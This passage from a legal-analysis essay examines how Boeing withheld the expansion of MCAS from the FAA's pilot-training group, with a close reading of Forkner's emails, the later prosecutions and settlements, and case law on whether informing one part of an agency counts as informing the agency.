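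Five days later, Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He messaged his fellow technical pilot that it was "running rampant in the sim on me" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". Around the same time, Forkner asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could activate outside wind-up turns and suggested specialists who could tell him more. An AEG official asked Forkner about the simulator flight, but Forkner did not mention the expansion of MCAS.

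On November 17 the AEG sent Boeing a draft of its report, which still referred to MCAS. Boeing returned its comments on November 22. Forkner proposed deleting the reference and wrote, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." On January 17, 2017, he reminded the AEG to delete it, writing "recall we decided we weren't going to cover it" because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope".

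The AEG removed all information about MCAS from the report and published it on July 5, 2017, with a Level B requirement. Two days later, a Boeing employee sent the "final and approved" report to at least two US airlines.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The AEG learned only afterwards that MCAS could activate at low speeds. Forkner had left Boeing by then, and the colleague from the 2016 chat held Forkner's former job. According to the Statement of Facts, the colleague told the AEG official that he had not known about the expansion either. He also caused Boeing to give the AEG a presentation stating that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report.

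Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 on board and bringing the total to 346. The United States grounded the MAX three days later.

### Honest error, half-truth or lie

On the admitted facts, Boeing's employees were honest with the AEG at first and dishonest later.

| When | What Boeing told the AEG | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015 | MCAS activates only in high-speed wind-up turns | True at the time |
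| From the expansion until November 15, 2016 | Nothing about the expansion | Honest error by the two pilots, who did not know; selective disclosure by Boeing |
| Shortly after November 15, 2016 | Forkner discusses his simulator flight but leaves out the expansion | Failure to correct, and a half-truth if his answer implied that he had seen nothing new |
| November 2016 and January 2017 | Delete MCAS because it is outside the normal operating envelope | Half-truth, and arguably a false statement |
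| After the Lion Air crash | Forkner's successor had not known about the expansion | False statement |
| After the Lion Air crash | Boeing and the AEG had agreed to remove MCAS | Half-truth |

Forkner's message about having "basically lied" is poor evidence of a lie, though it sounds like a confession. His 2015 description of MCAS was true, and if he repeated it after MCAS was expanded, he still believed it. His colleague's reply fairly reflected the traditional definition of lying. The message matters mainly because it shows when both men seem to have realized that the AEG was relying on outdated information.

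Other Boeing employees had known about the expansion of MCAS for longer. Combining their knowledge with the pilots' statements would have raised the problem of collective knowledge from *Bank of New England*. Prosecutors avoided this problem by dating the conspiracy from November 2016, when the two pilots dealing with the AEG also knew about the expansion.

Boeing's presentation after the Lion Air crash was a half-truth. The AEG had agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, but on the basis of the old design, and Boeing's slides omitted that two of its employees had known about the new design before the AEG published the report.

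### The reason Forkner gave

An airplane's normal operating envelope is roughly the range of speeds, altitudes and maneuvers it should encounter in ordinary service. Forkner gave the AEG a reason to delete the reference when he wrote that MCAS was outside this envelope, and that statement is more damaging to Boeing than the two pilots' silence.

If the two men had said nothing after November 15, prosecutors would have needed to show that they had a duty to speak. Prosecutors could have argued that the AEG was still relying on the 2015 briefing, which resembles the common-law duty to correct, and that both men understood it was their job to keep the AEG informed. But *Safavian* shows that courts can require a more specific legal duty before they punish concealment, and Congress didn't tighten the rules for aircraft manufacturers until 2020.

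The two emails make that question much less important, because Forkner chose to explain in them why the AEG could ignore MCAS. An official reading his explanation would reasonably have assumed it was still correct. He also reminded the AEG, with the words "we agreed" and "we decided", that it had already considered the point, which gave it less reason to reconsider it.

If Forkner had said nothing, MCAS would also have stayed in the draft, where another official, an airline or a pilot might have seen it and asked what the system did. His request to take it out removed that chance, and pilots received manuals with no information about MCAS.

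It is harder to decide whether the explanation was false. MCAS could now activate across almost the entire speed range, so "way outside the normal operating envelope" sounds plainly untrue. A defender could reply that MCAS was still supposed to activate only at a high angle of attack, which airline pilots normally avoid at any speed, so its intended function remained outside normal flight.

The reply has some force if the question is whether Forkner's words were literally true, as it would be under the perjury law in *Bronston*. But it does not show that his words were a fair summary. The software responded to the angle that the plane's sensor registered, and a faulty sensor could report a dangerous angle during an ordinary climb. The AEG also thought that "outside the envelope" referred to one unusual high-speed turn. The emails therefore misled the AEG even if each word is defensible, and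 a charge of using dishonest means to obstruct an agency does not require a literally false statement.

The missing fact was also material, because the AEG had based Level B partly on the narrow version of MCAS. Forkner had acknowledged that the approval assumed no significant changes, and had described a disclosure that sounded less significant as a threat to it. This does not prove that the AEG would have required simulator training in 2016. It might have kept Level B and added a page on MCAS to the report, but that would still have told pilots that the system existed.

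### Did the certification staff know?

Boeing's best answer to the charge of hiding MCAS is that it told other people at the FAA. Prosecutors accepted this in 2021 and gave it as one reason for not imposing an independent monitor on the company. But investigations of the plane's certification suggest that only some certification staff understood the change to MCAS.

The expansion also made MCAS more powerful. Air flows over the tail more slowly at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on each movement from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees. The Statement of Facts describes the wider speed range in detail but does not mention the larger movement, although it says the speed range was one of several changes.

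In June 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general published a factual timeline of the certification, without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Boeing had mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013, but Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the company focused on the larger engines and other differences from the older plane. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail.

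During flight testing in 2016, Boeing increased MCAS's power to push the plane's nose down. The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit documents detailing this change to the FAA. The Los Angeles Times reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

| FAA group | Its part in the approval | What it knew about the stronger MCAS |
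| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight-test staff | Flying and testing the plane | Knew about the change |
| Certification engineers | Reviewing the safety of the plane's systems | Key engineers said they did not know |
| AEG | Setting pilot training | Did not know until after the Lion Air crash |

Even the flight tests gave an incomplete picture. Boeing was still updating MCAS in late 2016, and some of the final tests of the plane's control systems used the older, weaker version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

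The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators, had reached similar conclusions in October 2019. It found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system, that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments when the design changed, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge the company's work independently. A safety assessment records how severe the effects of a failure could be, so engineers who relied on one written for the weaker MCAS would have underestimated the danger even if a colleague had flown the stronger version.

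The Statement of Facts is therefore a little misleading. Boeing did disclose the expansion to people responsible for airworthiness, since flight-test staff took part in the airworthiness decision. But a reader of the Statement would probably conclude that the engineers who assessed the plane's systems also knew.

The strongest evidence that Boeing deceived those engineers is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which includes a section called "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could increase the certification and training work, and they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* said this veiling of details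 "comes close to deception".

The House report describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The report lists the test result among the crucial information that Boeing withheld from the FAA, airlines and pilots. If Boeing told the FAA that pilots could handle such a failure but left out this test, the omission made its safety case a half-truth.

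Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. The inspector general's later audit was less critical of Boeing. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. For example, the guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old design.

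Both accounts could be right, since a company can play down a system while following rules that never require it to explain the system properly. Boeing did not fully inform the certification staff about MCAS, but the case that it deceived them is weaker than the case that it deceived the AEG. Prosecutors did not charge Boeing with deceiving the certification staff, and there is no equivalent of Forkner's emails, in which someone who apparently knew the new facts gave an official an outdated reason for ignoring MCAS.

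### Forkner's trial

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021, and he went on trial in Texas in March 2022. Prosecutors argued that he had committed wire fraud by deceiving the AEG as part of a scheme to obtain money for Boeing from its airline customers. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him on all four counts.

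The defense explains the early events well. Nobody seems to have told Forkner about the expansion before his simulator flight, and his colleague said as much in the chat. The defense accounts less fully for the emails he wrote in November 2016 and January 2017, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed. But he may not have been sure what he had seen. His message described the activation as what a simulator engineer "thinks is happening", and he could have attributed it to a simulator fault.

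The Statement of Facts makes that explanation less plausible, because it reports that a senior engineer confirmed the wider scope. But it records Boeing's admissions, which Forkner had not agreed to, and prosecutors still had to prove their case against him.

Jurors do not have to explain an acquittal, and these may have doubted that Forkner understood the expansion, that he meant to deceive anyone or that his emails had much to do with the airlines' money. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, while the charge against Boeing required only a conspiracy to obstruct the AEG by dishonest means. The verdict is therefore compatible with the AEG having received misleading information. Still, a jury considered nearly the same evidence and was not convinced that Forkner, who wrote the emails, was guilty.

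At a hearing in May 2022, a prosecutor told the judge that the government's position against Boeing "has not improved over the past 16 months", and mentioned the acquittal. Boeing (2024) quoted this remark in a court filing that defended a proposed plea deal against objections from the victims' families.

Boeing's filing added that the judge had later found a key witness, the AEG official whom Forkner had supposedly defrauded, not credible. One reason was that the official had been invited to the meetings where Boeing employees briefed the FAA on the full scope of MCAS, and had chosen not to attend.

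That weakens the claim that the AEG depended entirely on two pilots. It might also help Forkner if he thought the official already knew, although according to the Statement of Facts he recognized that the AEG was mistaken. It does not make the emails accurate, since an official who missed the briefings would still have relied on the reason given in the emails. Whether telling the official's colleagues counts as telling the official is a separate legal question.

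Boeing had an obvious interest in stressing these difficulties. It was arguing that the deal was not too lenient, and a weak government case made the deal seem more reasonable. Boeing also pointed out in the filing that a court cannot convict on an uncorroborated confession. Even the company's admissions might not have guaranteed a conviction if prosecutors could no longer support them with a credible witness.

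### How the case against Boeing ended

Under the January 2021 agreement, prosecutors deferred the case for three years in return for just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal fine. The fine equaled Boeing's estimated saving on training, so any deterrent effect had to come from the compensation and the other costs of the crashes.

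The families objected that prosecutors had negotiated the deal without consulting them. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed relatives of the people who died, which made them crime victims with a right to be heard. This was the closest any court in the criminal case came to finding that the deception caused the crashes, but the judge applied a more-likely-than-not standard and ruled only for the purpose of victims' rights.

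Boeing accepts that the design of MCAS contributed to the crashes, but denies that its statements to the AEG caused them. Prosecutors believed they could not prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt. Pilots who had read about MCAS and practiced responding to it would plausibly have had a better chance, but an honest account to the AEG would not have fixed the software or the sensor. Juries in the civil cases have dealt with damages instead, and Boeing had already accepted responsibility for the crashes in that litigation. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes one family preparing to ask a third jury for damages.

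The Department of Justice revived the criminal case in May 2024, when it declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. An accident on an Alaska Airlines MAX that January had led to new scrutiny of Boeing's factories. Prosecutors said that Boeing had failed to extend its anti-fraud program properly to manufacturing, where it had received hundreds of reports of problems with the stamps that workers use to record finished work. At its 787 plant in South Carolina, false stamps had made the company's systems show required steps as complete when they were not. The alleged breach did not involve MCAS, and Boeing denied breaching the agreement.

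Boeing nevertheless agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, mainly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. His decision did not depend on whether Boeing was guilty.

In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million, which brought its fines to the legal maximum of $487.2 million, twice the estimated gain. It also promised $444.5 million more for the families and at least $455 million for compliance, quality and safety programs. An independent consultant replaced the proposed monitor.

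Boeing again accepted the Statement of Facts and expressly admitted that the facts amounted to a violation of § 371. This is the strongest official conclusion that the company deceived the AEG, but it is an admission rather than a finding by a judge or jury, and Boeing made it in return for an end to the prosecution.

The agreement leaves open how far up the company the deception went. In 2021, prosecutors stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. They did not repeat this in their reasons for the 2025 agreement. The *Victims' Families' Proffer of Facts* (2022), a list of what the families hoped to prove at a hearing, alleges that senior managers were involved in deceiving the FAA. Boeing replied that nobody had proved the families' additional allegations in court. This was true, but Boeing had also settled the case that might have tested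 them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* page records that O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He held that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons for dropping the case. He did not have to decide whether Boeing had deceived anyone.

The families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to intervene, but three judges refused on March 31 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). They held that the Department had not violated the families' right to consultation in 2025, and that objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because that agreement was no longer in force. They also held that the victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The judges wrote as background that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes,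 but they did not have to decide that question. The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

O'Connor dismissed the charge without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring it again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. The agreement runs until at least May 2027 unless the Department ends it early.

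## Whether telling one part of an agency counts as telling the agency

A company in Boeing's position has an obvious defense. It told the FAA's flight-test staff that MCAS could now activate at low speed, and the AEG official who dealt with its pilots chose not to attend the briefings on it. If the news never reached the people deciding on pilot training, the FAA had only itself to blame. Boeing settled, so no jury had to decide whether this defense works. Set out in full, it would go roughly like this:

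1. The agency is one legal person, and its offices are only parts of it.
2. An agency can know things only through its staff, so it knows whatever they learn at work.
3. Nobody can deceive an agency about a fact it already knows.

It would follow that a company that has told one office has told the agency, and cannot have deceived it.

### One government, many decisions

Legal unity is not enough to make telling one part of an agency count as telling another. The AEG has no legal existence separate from the FAA, but the FAA and every other federal agency are likewise parts of the United States government. If legal unity were enough, a company could tell the FDA something and claim to have told the patent office.

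Companies that make drugs and medical devices have a reason to tell the FDA and the patent office different things. The FDA is easier to satisfy if a product closely resembles one already on the market, while the patent office grants patents only for things that are new. Applicants owe the patent office a duty of candor, which includes disclosing any earlier product or publication ("prior art") that they know is material. If they hide it to deceive the office, the patent becomes unenforceable.

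Bruno Independent Living Aids applied for a patent on a stairlift in November 1991. The following April, its director of engineering, William Belson, wrote to the FDA for permission to sell the lift. He described it as "similar in design and function" to lifts made by a company called Cheney, and enclosed information about one of them, the Wecolator. Belson was also involved in the patent application, but nobody at Bruno told the patent office about the Wecolator.

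Bruno later sued a competitor for infringement and had to admit that the patent claims it relied on were invalid. The trial judge inferred that Bruno had meant to deceive the patent office and ordered it to pay $399,459.32 of the competitor's legal fees. Bruno argued on appeal that the comparison with Cheney's lifts mattered only to the FDA. In *Bruno Independent Living v. Acorn Mobility* (2005), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, called this distinction "disingenuous" and upheld the award.

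The same court took a similar view of a company selling injectable epinephrine (adrenaline). Belcher Pharmaceuticals told the FDA that a pH range of 2.8 to 3.3 was the "old" range for the drug, and proposed a lower one. When the FDA asked for more data on the lower range, Belcher's consultants advised it to return to the old one to avoid delay, and it did.

Belcher's chief executive then applied for a patent on a formulation with a pH of 2.8 to 3.3. The examiner rejected it as obvious because an earlier Canadian application covered 2.2 to 5.0. Belcher's side replied that the narrower range "was unexpectedly found to be critical", and the examiner accepted this. But the company had tested three batches of a rival product on sale and found pH values of 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1. Its chief science officer, Darren Rubin, had worked on both the FDA application and the patent, and he withheld information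 about the rival product from the examiner.

Rubin testified that he had thought the earlier products irrelevant because they contained more of the active ingredient than their labels stated. The trial judge did not believe him and found that intent to deceive was the only reasonable inference. The Federal Circuit affirmed that the patent was unenforceable in *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc* (2021). An old range could in principle turn out to be critical, so the two descriptions did not strictly contradict each other. Belcher's mistake was presenting the range as a discovery while withholding a product that already used it.

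Disclosure to the FDA did not protect either company and helped prove the case against them, because each filing showed what an employee knew when he dealt with the patent office. It also mattered that the same person had worked on both submissions. If two employees who never spoke had handled them, a court would have had to combine their knowledge, which courts are reluctant to do in fraud cases.

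According to Cooley's *Inconsistent Positions at FDA and USPTO Render Patent Unenforceable* (2021), the decision in Belcher's case prompted Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis to ask the patent office to act against applicants who make conflicting statements to different agencies.

The patent cases do not settle whether telling one office of an agency counts as telling the whole agency. The FDA and the patent office belong to different departments and have little reason to compare files, whereas two FAA offices might be expected to share information. Patent applicants also have an explicit duty of candor, which many other companies lack. But the cases do show that telling one agency does not count as telling another merely because both are part of the same government.

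### When an employee's knowledge counts as the employer's

The second premise relies on imputation, a doctrine in agency law. Agency law covers anyone (an "agent") who acts on behalf of someone else (a "principal"), such as an employee acting for an employer. The term "agency" here doesn't refer to government agencies.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a principal as knowing what an agent knows if the fact is material to the agent's duties. This prevents a principal from avoiding knowledge of unwelcome facts by having someone else receive them. The rule does not apply if the agent is working against the principal or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret. A formal notice is also effective if the company gives it to one of the principal's employees who has, or reasonably appears to have, authority to receive it.

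In the valve example, an engineer in the licensing office learns that a valve stuck in the tenth test. The fact is material to his job, so his knowledge counts as the inspectorate's when it decides on the license. If he mentions it over lunch to a colleague who runs the payroll, her knowledge adds nothing to what the inspectorate is treated as knowing. It is harder to say whether his knowledge also counts for the training decision, because he does not make that decision. The argument that it does is fairly strong if his duties include passing safety findings to other offices, and weak if the inspectorate keeps the two reviews separate and asks companies to file with each.

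A more basic difficulty is that imputation determines who bears a loss and does not describe what anybody believes. If a buyer's agent knows that a third person has a claim on a piece of land, the buyer may have to honor the claim even if the agent never mentioned it. That is reasonable because the buyer chose the agent and the claimant did nothing wrong. The rule is much less reasonable when the person invoking it caused the misunderstanding.

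Companies are also in a weak position to argue that a whole agency knows what one part of it knows, because they benefit when courts refuse to combine different employees' knowledge to find a company dishonest. It would be odd to treat agencies differently.

### The body that makes the decision

Whether a false statement to officials is material depends on the decision it could affect. In the Supreme Court case *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government was trying to revoke the citizenship of a man who had misstated his date and place of birth. Justice Scalia wrote that a misrepresentation or concealment is material if it has a natural tendency to affect the immigration service's decisions. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 911 Materiality* quotes the general version of this test, which refers to the decision of "the decision-making body to which it was addressed".

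In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements in federal mortgage papers, the Supreme Court held that a jury, rather than the judge, must decide whether such a statement is material. The Court did not define materiality, because both sides had accepted the *Kungys* wording, but it set out the questions a jury has to answer: what the defendant said, "what decision was the agency trying to make", and then whether the statement was material to that decision.

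The wording can also help defendants. JD Supra's *Third Circuit Distinguishes Bad Acts* describes a case in which an appeals court reversed a defendant's convictions because prosecutors had not shown that his false statement could influence any decision by the judge who received it. The court noted that a statement can be relevant without being material.

In Boeing's case, the statement was that the AEG could leave MCAS out of its report, and the decision was how to train pilots. A company could object that the "body" in *Kungys* was the whole immigration service, so here it should be the whole FAA. Even on that reading, the FAA was deciding about training when it received the statement, and the flight-test staff did not make that decision.

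*Kungys* and *Gaudin* do not refute the company's argument by themselves, because they address which facts matter rather than who counts as knowing them. *Brogan v. United States* (1998) is more relevant. Investigators asked a union officer whether he had taken money from an employer, and he said no. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for lying even though the investigators already had records showing that he had taken the money. A person can therefore commit a crime by lying to officials who know the truth.

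A half-truth is different because it misleads only a reader who does not know the missing fact. If the training office has seen all ten results, a list of nine passes will not deceive it. The third premise is therefore true of individual people. The company's argument fails because "knows" changes meaning within it. The agency knows the fact only in the sense that the law may treat an employee's knowledge as the agency's, but deception depends on what the deciding official believes.

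### When one agency approves and another pays

Courts have argued most about divided knowledge in False Claims Act cases. Under *Escobar*, if the government kept paying despite actual knowledge of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. But the FDA approves drugs and other agencies pay for them, so both sides have reason to argue about whose knowledge counts.

Onyx is a liquid that doctors inject into malformed blood vessels in the brain to block them before surgery. Jeffrey D'Agostino, a former sales representative, alleged that its makers had misled the FDA to get it approved. He said they had disclaimed uses that they later promoted, exaggerated the training they would give doctors, and left out safety information about the Onyx molecule, including its failure in an earlier device. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which had received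 none of these statements, reimbursed the doctors and hospitals that used Onyx.

In the First Circuit's *D'Agostino v. EV3, Inc* (2016), Judge Kayatta upheld the dismissal. D'Agostino had argued that the statements "could have" influenced the FDA. Kayatta replied that if the FDA would have approved Onyx anyway, CMS would still have paid, so the alleged fraud caused no loss. The FDA had apparently neither recalled nor relabeled the product in the six years since D'Agostino had come forward. Unless some official action confirmed what the FDA would have done, Kayatta would not let a jury guess. He asked how anyone could prove it, especially if former and current officials disagreed, and worried that nervous applicants would swamp the FDA with data.

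The First Circuit's *Nargol v. DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc* (2017) extended this reasoning to a maker of artificial hips. By 2018, though, the FDA's inaction over Onyx looked like weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. *The Other Shoe Drops on ev3* (Thomas and Walsh, 2018) reported that the company had agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor under the food and drug laws, apparently on the same basic facts. It would pay $11.9 million in criminal penalties and forfeit $6 million.

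Gerasimos Petratos, who had run healthcare data analytics at Genentech, alleged that the company suppressed data about the side effects of its cancer drug Avastin. He said this led doctors to prescribe too much of it and to certify to Medicare that the treatment was "reasonable and necessary". He argued that materiality should be judged by what mattered to the doctors, since they were the ones Genentech had misled.

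The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *U.S. ex rel. Petratos v. Genentech* (2017), because the Act protects the government's money and the government decides whether to pay. Petratos did not dispute that CMS would have paid even with full knowledge, so his case failed. He had also given his evidence to the FDA and the Department of Justice in 2010 and 2011. The FDA had since approved Avastin for three more uses, and the Department had taken no action. The judges accepted that his allegations might be true, but thought a suit under the Act was the wrong way to pursue them.

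Jeff Campie was a senior quality manager at Gilead, which sold HIV drugs to the government. He and Sherilyn Campie, another former employee, alleged that Gilead bought an active ingredient from an unapproved plant in China and relabeled it to look as if it came from an approved plant in South Korea. When Gilead later asked the FDA to approve the Chinese supplier, it reported that three batches had passed testing. According to the Campies, two had failed, one with microbial contamination and traces of arsenic. Gilead allegedly replaced those two batches with new ones and did not tell the FDA about the failures.

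In *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had dismissed the case partly because any fraud was on the FDA, which had not paid for the drugs. Judge Molloy wrote that the connection between the omissions and the claim for payment mattered, not which agency received which document. He also counted it against the company that the FDA and CMS both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, since this meant the alleged fraud was on that department throughout.

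Gilead pointed out that the FDA had learned of some of the problems and left its approval in place. Molloy gave three reasons not to read much into that:

- Gilead would be using an approval it had allegedly obtained by fraud as a shield against liability for the fraud.
- The FDA may keep a drug on the market for reasons unrelated to whether the government overpaid.
- Gilead had stopped using the Chinese supplier, so later payments were for drugs without the defect.

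The two sides also disputed exactly what the government had known and when. Molloy left that for them to prove, but they never did. In 2018 the government told the Supreme Court that it would seek dismissal if the case returned to the trial court, because both sides would demand documents and testimony from the FDA to establish who had known what. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and a trial judge granted the government's request to dismiss it in November 2019.

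The broadest view of what counts as government knowledge comes from a case about Merck's mumps vaccine. The FDA licensed the vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bought it for children whose families could not afford it. In 2001 the FDA warned Merck that some batches might be too weak by the end of their shelf life. Merck worked out that 225 lots, or about 23 million doses, might fall below the strength on the label, and it identified the 107 weakest. Drafts of its reply to the FDA mentioned those 107 lots, but the final version gave only a general estimate of how potency would decline.

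Two former Merck laboratory workers, Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski, sued the company, alleging that it had misled the CDC. One of them had told the FDA in 2001 that colleagues were destroying test data. In *United States of America ex rel. Krahling v. Merck & Co* (2024), the Third Circuit assumed that Merck had made misrepresentations but ruled for the company because the misrepresentations were not material to the CDC's purchases. Judge Shwartz wrote that "Government" meant both the agency that pays and agencies with oversight, such as the FDA. Government lawyers had argued that they lacked actual knowledge because they had not yet "distilled and synthesized" everything they had received, but the court held that having the facts was enough.

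The ruling is not binding precedent, and the court could rely on more than the FDA's knowledge. The CDC's own studies had shown that the vaccine worked less well in the real world than in Merck's trials, and the CDC's director had received parts of the plaintiffs' expert evidence in 2019. The CDC signed about 18 annual contracts from 2001 to 2019 and kept buying the vaccine after a competitor's became available. The plaintiffs had also given up any claim that Merck defrauded the FDA.

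| Court and product | Whom the company allegedly misled | Who paid | Outcome | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Circuit, Onyx | FDA | CMS | Company won | The FDA never acted to confirm that fraud had won its approval |
| Third Circuit, Avastin | Doctors, by withholding data | CMS | Company won | CMS would have paid anyway |
| Ninth Circuit, HIV drugs | FDA and the paying agencies | Several agencies, including CMS | Case could proceed | Continued approval did not prove that the problems were immaterial |
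| Third Circuit, mumps vaccine | CDC | CDC | Company won | The government knew the facts and kept buying |

The First and Ninth Circuits disagree about what it proves when the FDA has heard about an alleged fraud and leaves its approval in place. The First Circuit treats this inaction as effectively decisive, while the Ninth Circuit treats it as one piece of evidence among others. The Food and Drug Law Institute called this an "uneasy circuit split" on its website.

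Judges also disagree about whose knowledge counts. When *Escobar* went back to the First Circuit, Judge Stahl distinguished the health inspectors who had looked into the clinic from the Medicaid office that paid it. Judge Shwartz counted both kinds of official. Her own court has not been consistent. A year earlier, it revived a case against a hospice company because the parties disputed when the government had acquired its knowledge, despite objections described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *U.S. ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2023). *United States of America ex rel. Krahling v. Merck* (2023), a brief by the TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, argued that the government may keep paying for many reasons even when it knows about a fraud.

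Companies in these cases used an agency's knowledge as evidence of how officials react to a fact, and keeping that purpose in mind reduces much of the disagreement. If the people who buy a vaccine learn that it is weaker than advertised and keep buying it, they probably do not care much. An oversight agency's reaction may also be useful evidence if the buyers normally follow its judgment. But if an office learns a fact and never passes it on, nobody can tell how the people making the decision would have reacted. Shwartz's broad definition therefore helps a company that told one office and misled another only if the officials who made the decision learned the fact and did not change course, or would have deferred to the office that knew.

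### Whose job it is to pass the fact along

Companies can fairly object to any rule that holds them responsible for what each office knows. They did not design the agency and usually cannot see who reads which file. Sending every fact to every office would produce the flood of paper that worried Kayatta. And an agency that loses a document should not be able to accuse the sender of fraud.

The FDA failed to pass on what it knew when it reviewed the antibiotic Ketek. The drug's maker, Aventis, had run a safety study of about 24,000 patients. An Alabama doctor, who enrolled more patients than any other doctor in the study, had fabricated data and later went to prison. FDA inspectors found serious problems at her clinic before the agency's outside advisory committee met in January 2003, but the FDA presented the study to the committee without mentioning them. It later explained that a criminal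 investigation had been under way. The committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, described the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007.

The committee only advised the FDA, which made the final decision and knew about the problems. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 and said it had relied on other evidence. But the committee's members were badly informed when they decided what to recommend.

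If Aventis had reported everything to the inspectors and assumed that the committee had heard it too, it would be unfair to blame the company for the vote. But a former employee of the contractor that monitored the study told a congressional hearing in 2008 that Aventis had known about the fraud, which the company denied. If she was right, the FDA's silence would not excuse Aventis for promoting the study to a committee that it knew had not been told about the fraud.

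The answer to the fairness objection is that a company does not have to monitor conversations between officials, but it may not take advantage of a gap it knows about. Forkner apparently knew what the AEG believed about MCAS and was already writing to it on that subject, so adding one accurate sentence would have taken him a minute.

### A test for the recipient

Whether telling one office was enough depends on four questions:

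1. **Who was making the decision?** The fact has to reach the people whose decision it could change, or someone whose job is to inform them.
2. **Who asked, or whom did the company address?** An office that asks a question should get its own answer, even if another office has already had one.
3. **What did the company know about the recipient's belief?** A company that can see that an official is mistaken cannot rely on her colleagues to correct her.
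4. **Had the agency assigned a channel?** If it told companies to send everything to one desk, they can normally assume that the desk will forward it.

No court appears to have adopted these as a single test, but each has some basis in the law. *Kungys* and *Gaudin* focus on the decision, and the Supreme Court's opinion in *Thompson* leaves room to consider the question a speaker was answering. The two patent cases depended on what an employee knew when he dealt with the second agency. Under agency law, a notice is effective if it reaches someone with authority to receive it.

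The third question should usually override the fourth. Using an assigned channel gives a company reason to believe that its message got through, but that reason disappears once the company learns that it did not. The case is harder when the company only suspects this. It should not have to investigate every ambiguous remark by an official, but if it has good reason to think that she is relying on an outdated fact, it can ask her.

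Three versions of the valve case show how this works.

In one case, the inspectorate tells companies to send all test results to a central desk. The company sends all ten, including the failure, but the desk never forwards them to the training office, which approves a short course without contacting the company. The company has told the inspectorate about the failure, and the inspectorate is responsible for the mistake.

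Now suppose the training office asks the company to check a draft of its decision, which states that the valves have never failed a test. The company corrects a misspelled name and returns the draft. It used the right channel the first time, but it now knows that the people choosing the course are mistaken. By correcting only the name, it implies that the rest is accurate, which makes its reply a half-truth regardless of what the central desk has on file.

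The last version, in which there is no central desk, is closer to Boeing's complaint about the official who missed the briefings. The company invites both offices to a meeting where it presents all ten results, but the training official does not come. A month later an engineer sends her the nine passes for use in a manual, sincerely believing that she has read the minutes. He has not committed fraud, because he did not mean to mislead her and did not know that she was mistaken. But he has not told her about the failure, and inviting her to a meeting is a poor substitute for telling her. If she replies that she is glad the valves have a clean record, he has to correct her.

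## Rules that require submissions to be complete

A regulator can avoid most arguments about whether a company intended to deceive by making a material omission from a submission a violation in itself. It then has to show only that the company left out something important. American nuclear regulators took this approach in the 1970s, after a utility failed to tell them about a geologic fault under its reactors.

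### The fault at North Anna

The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) planned four reactors at North Anna, in rural Louisa County. Its regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing.

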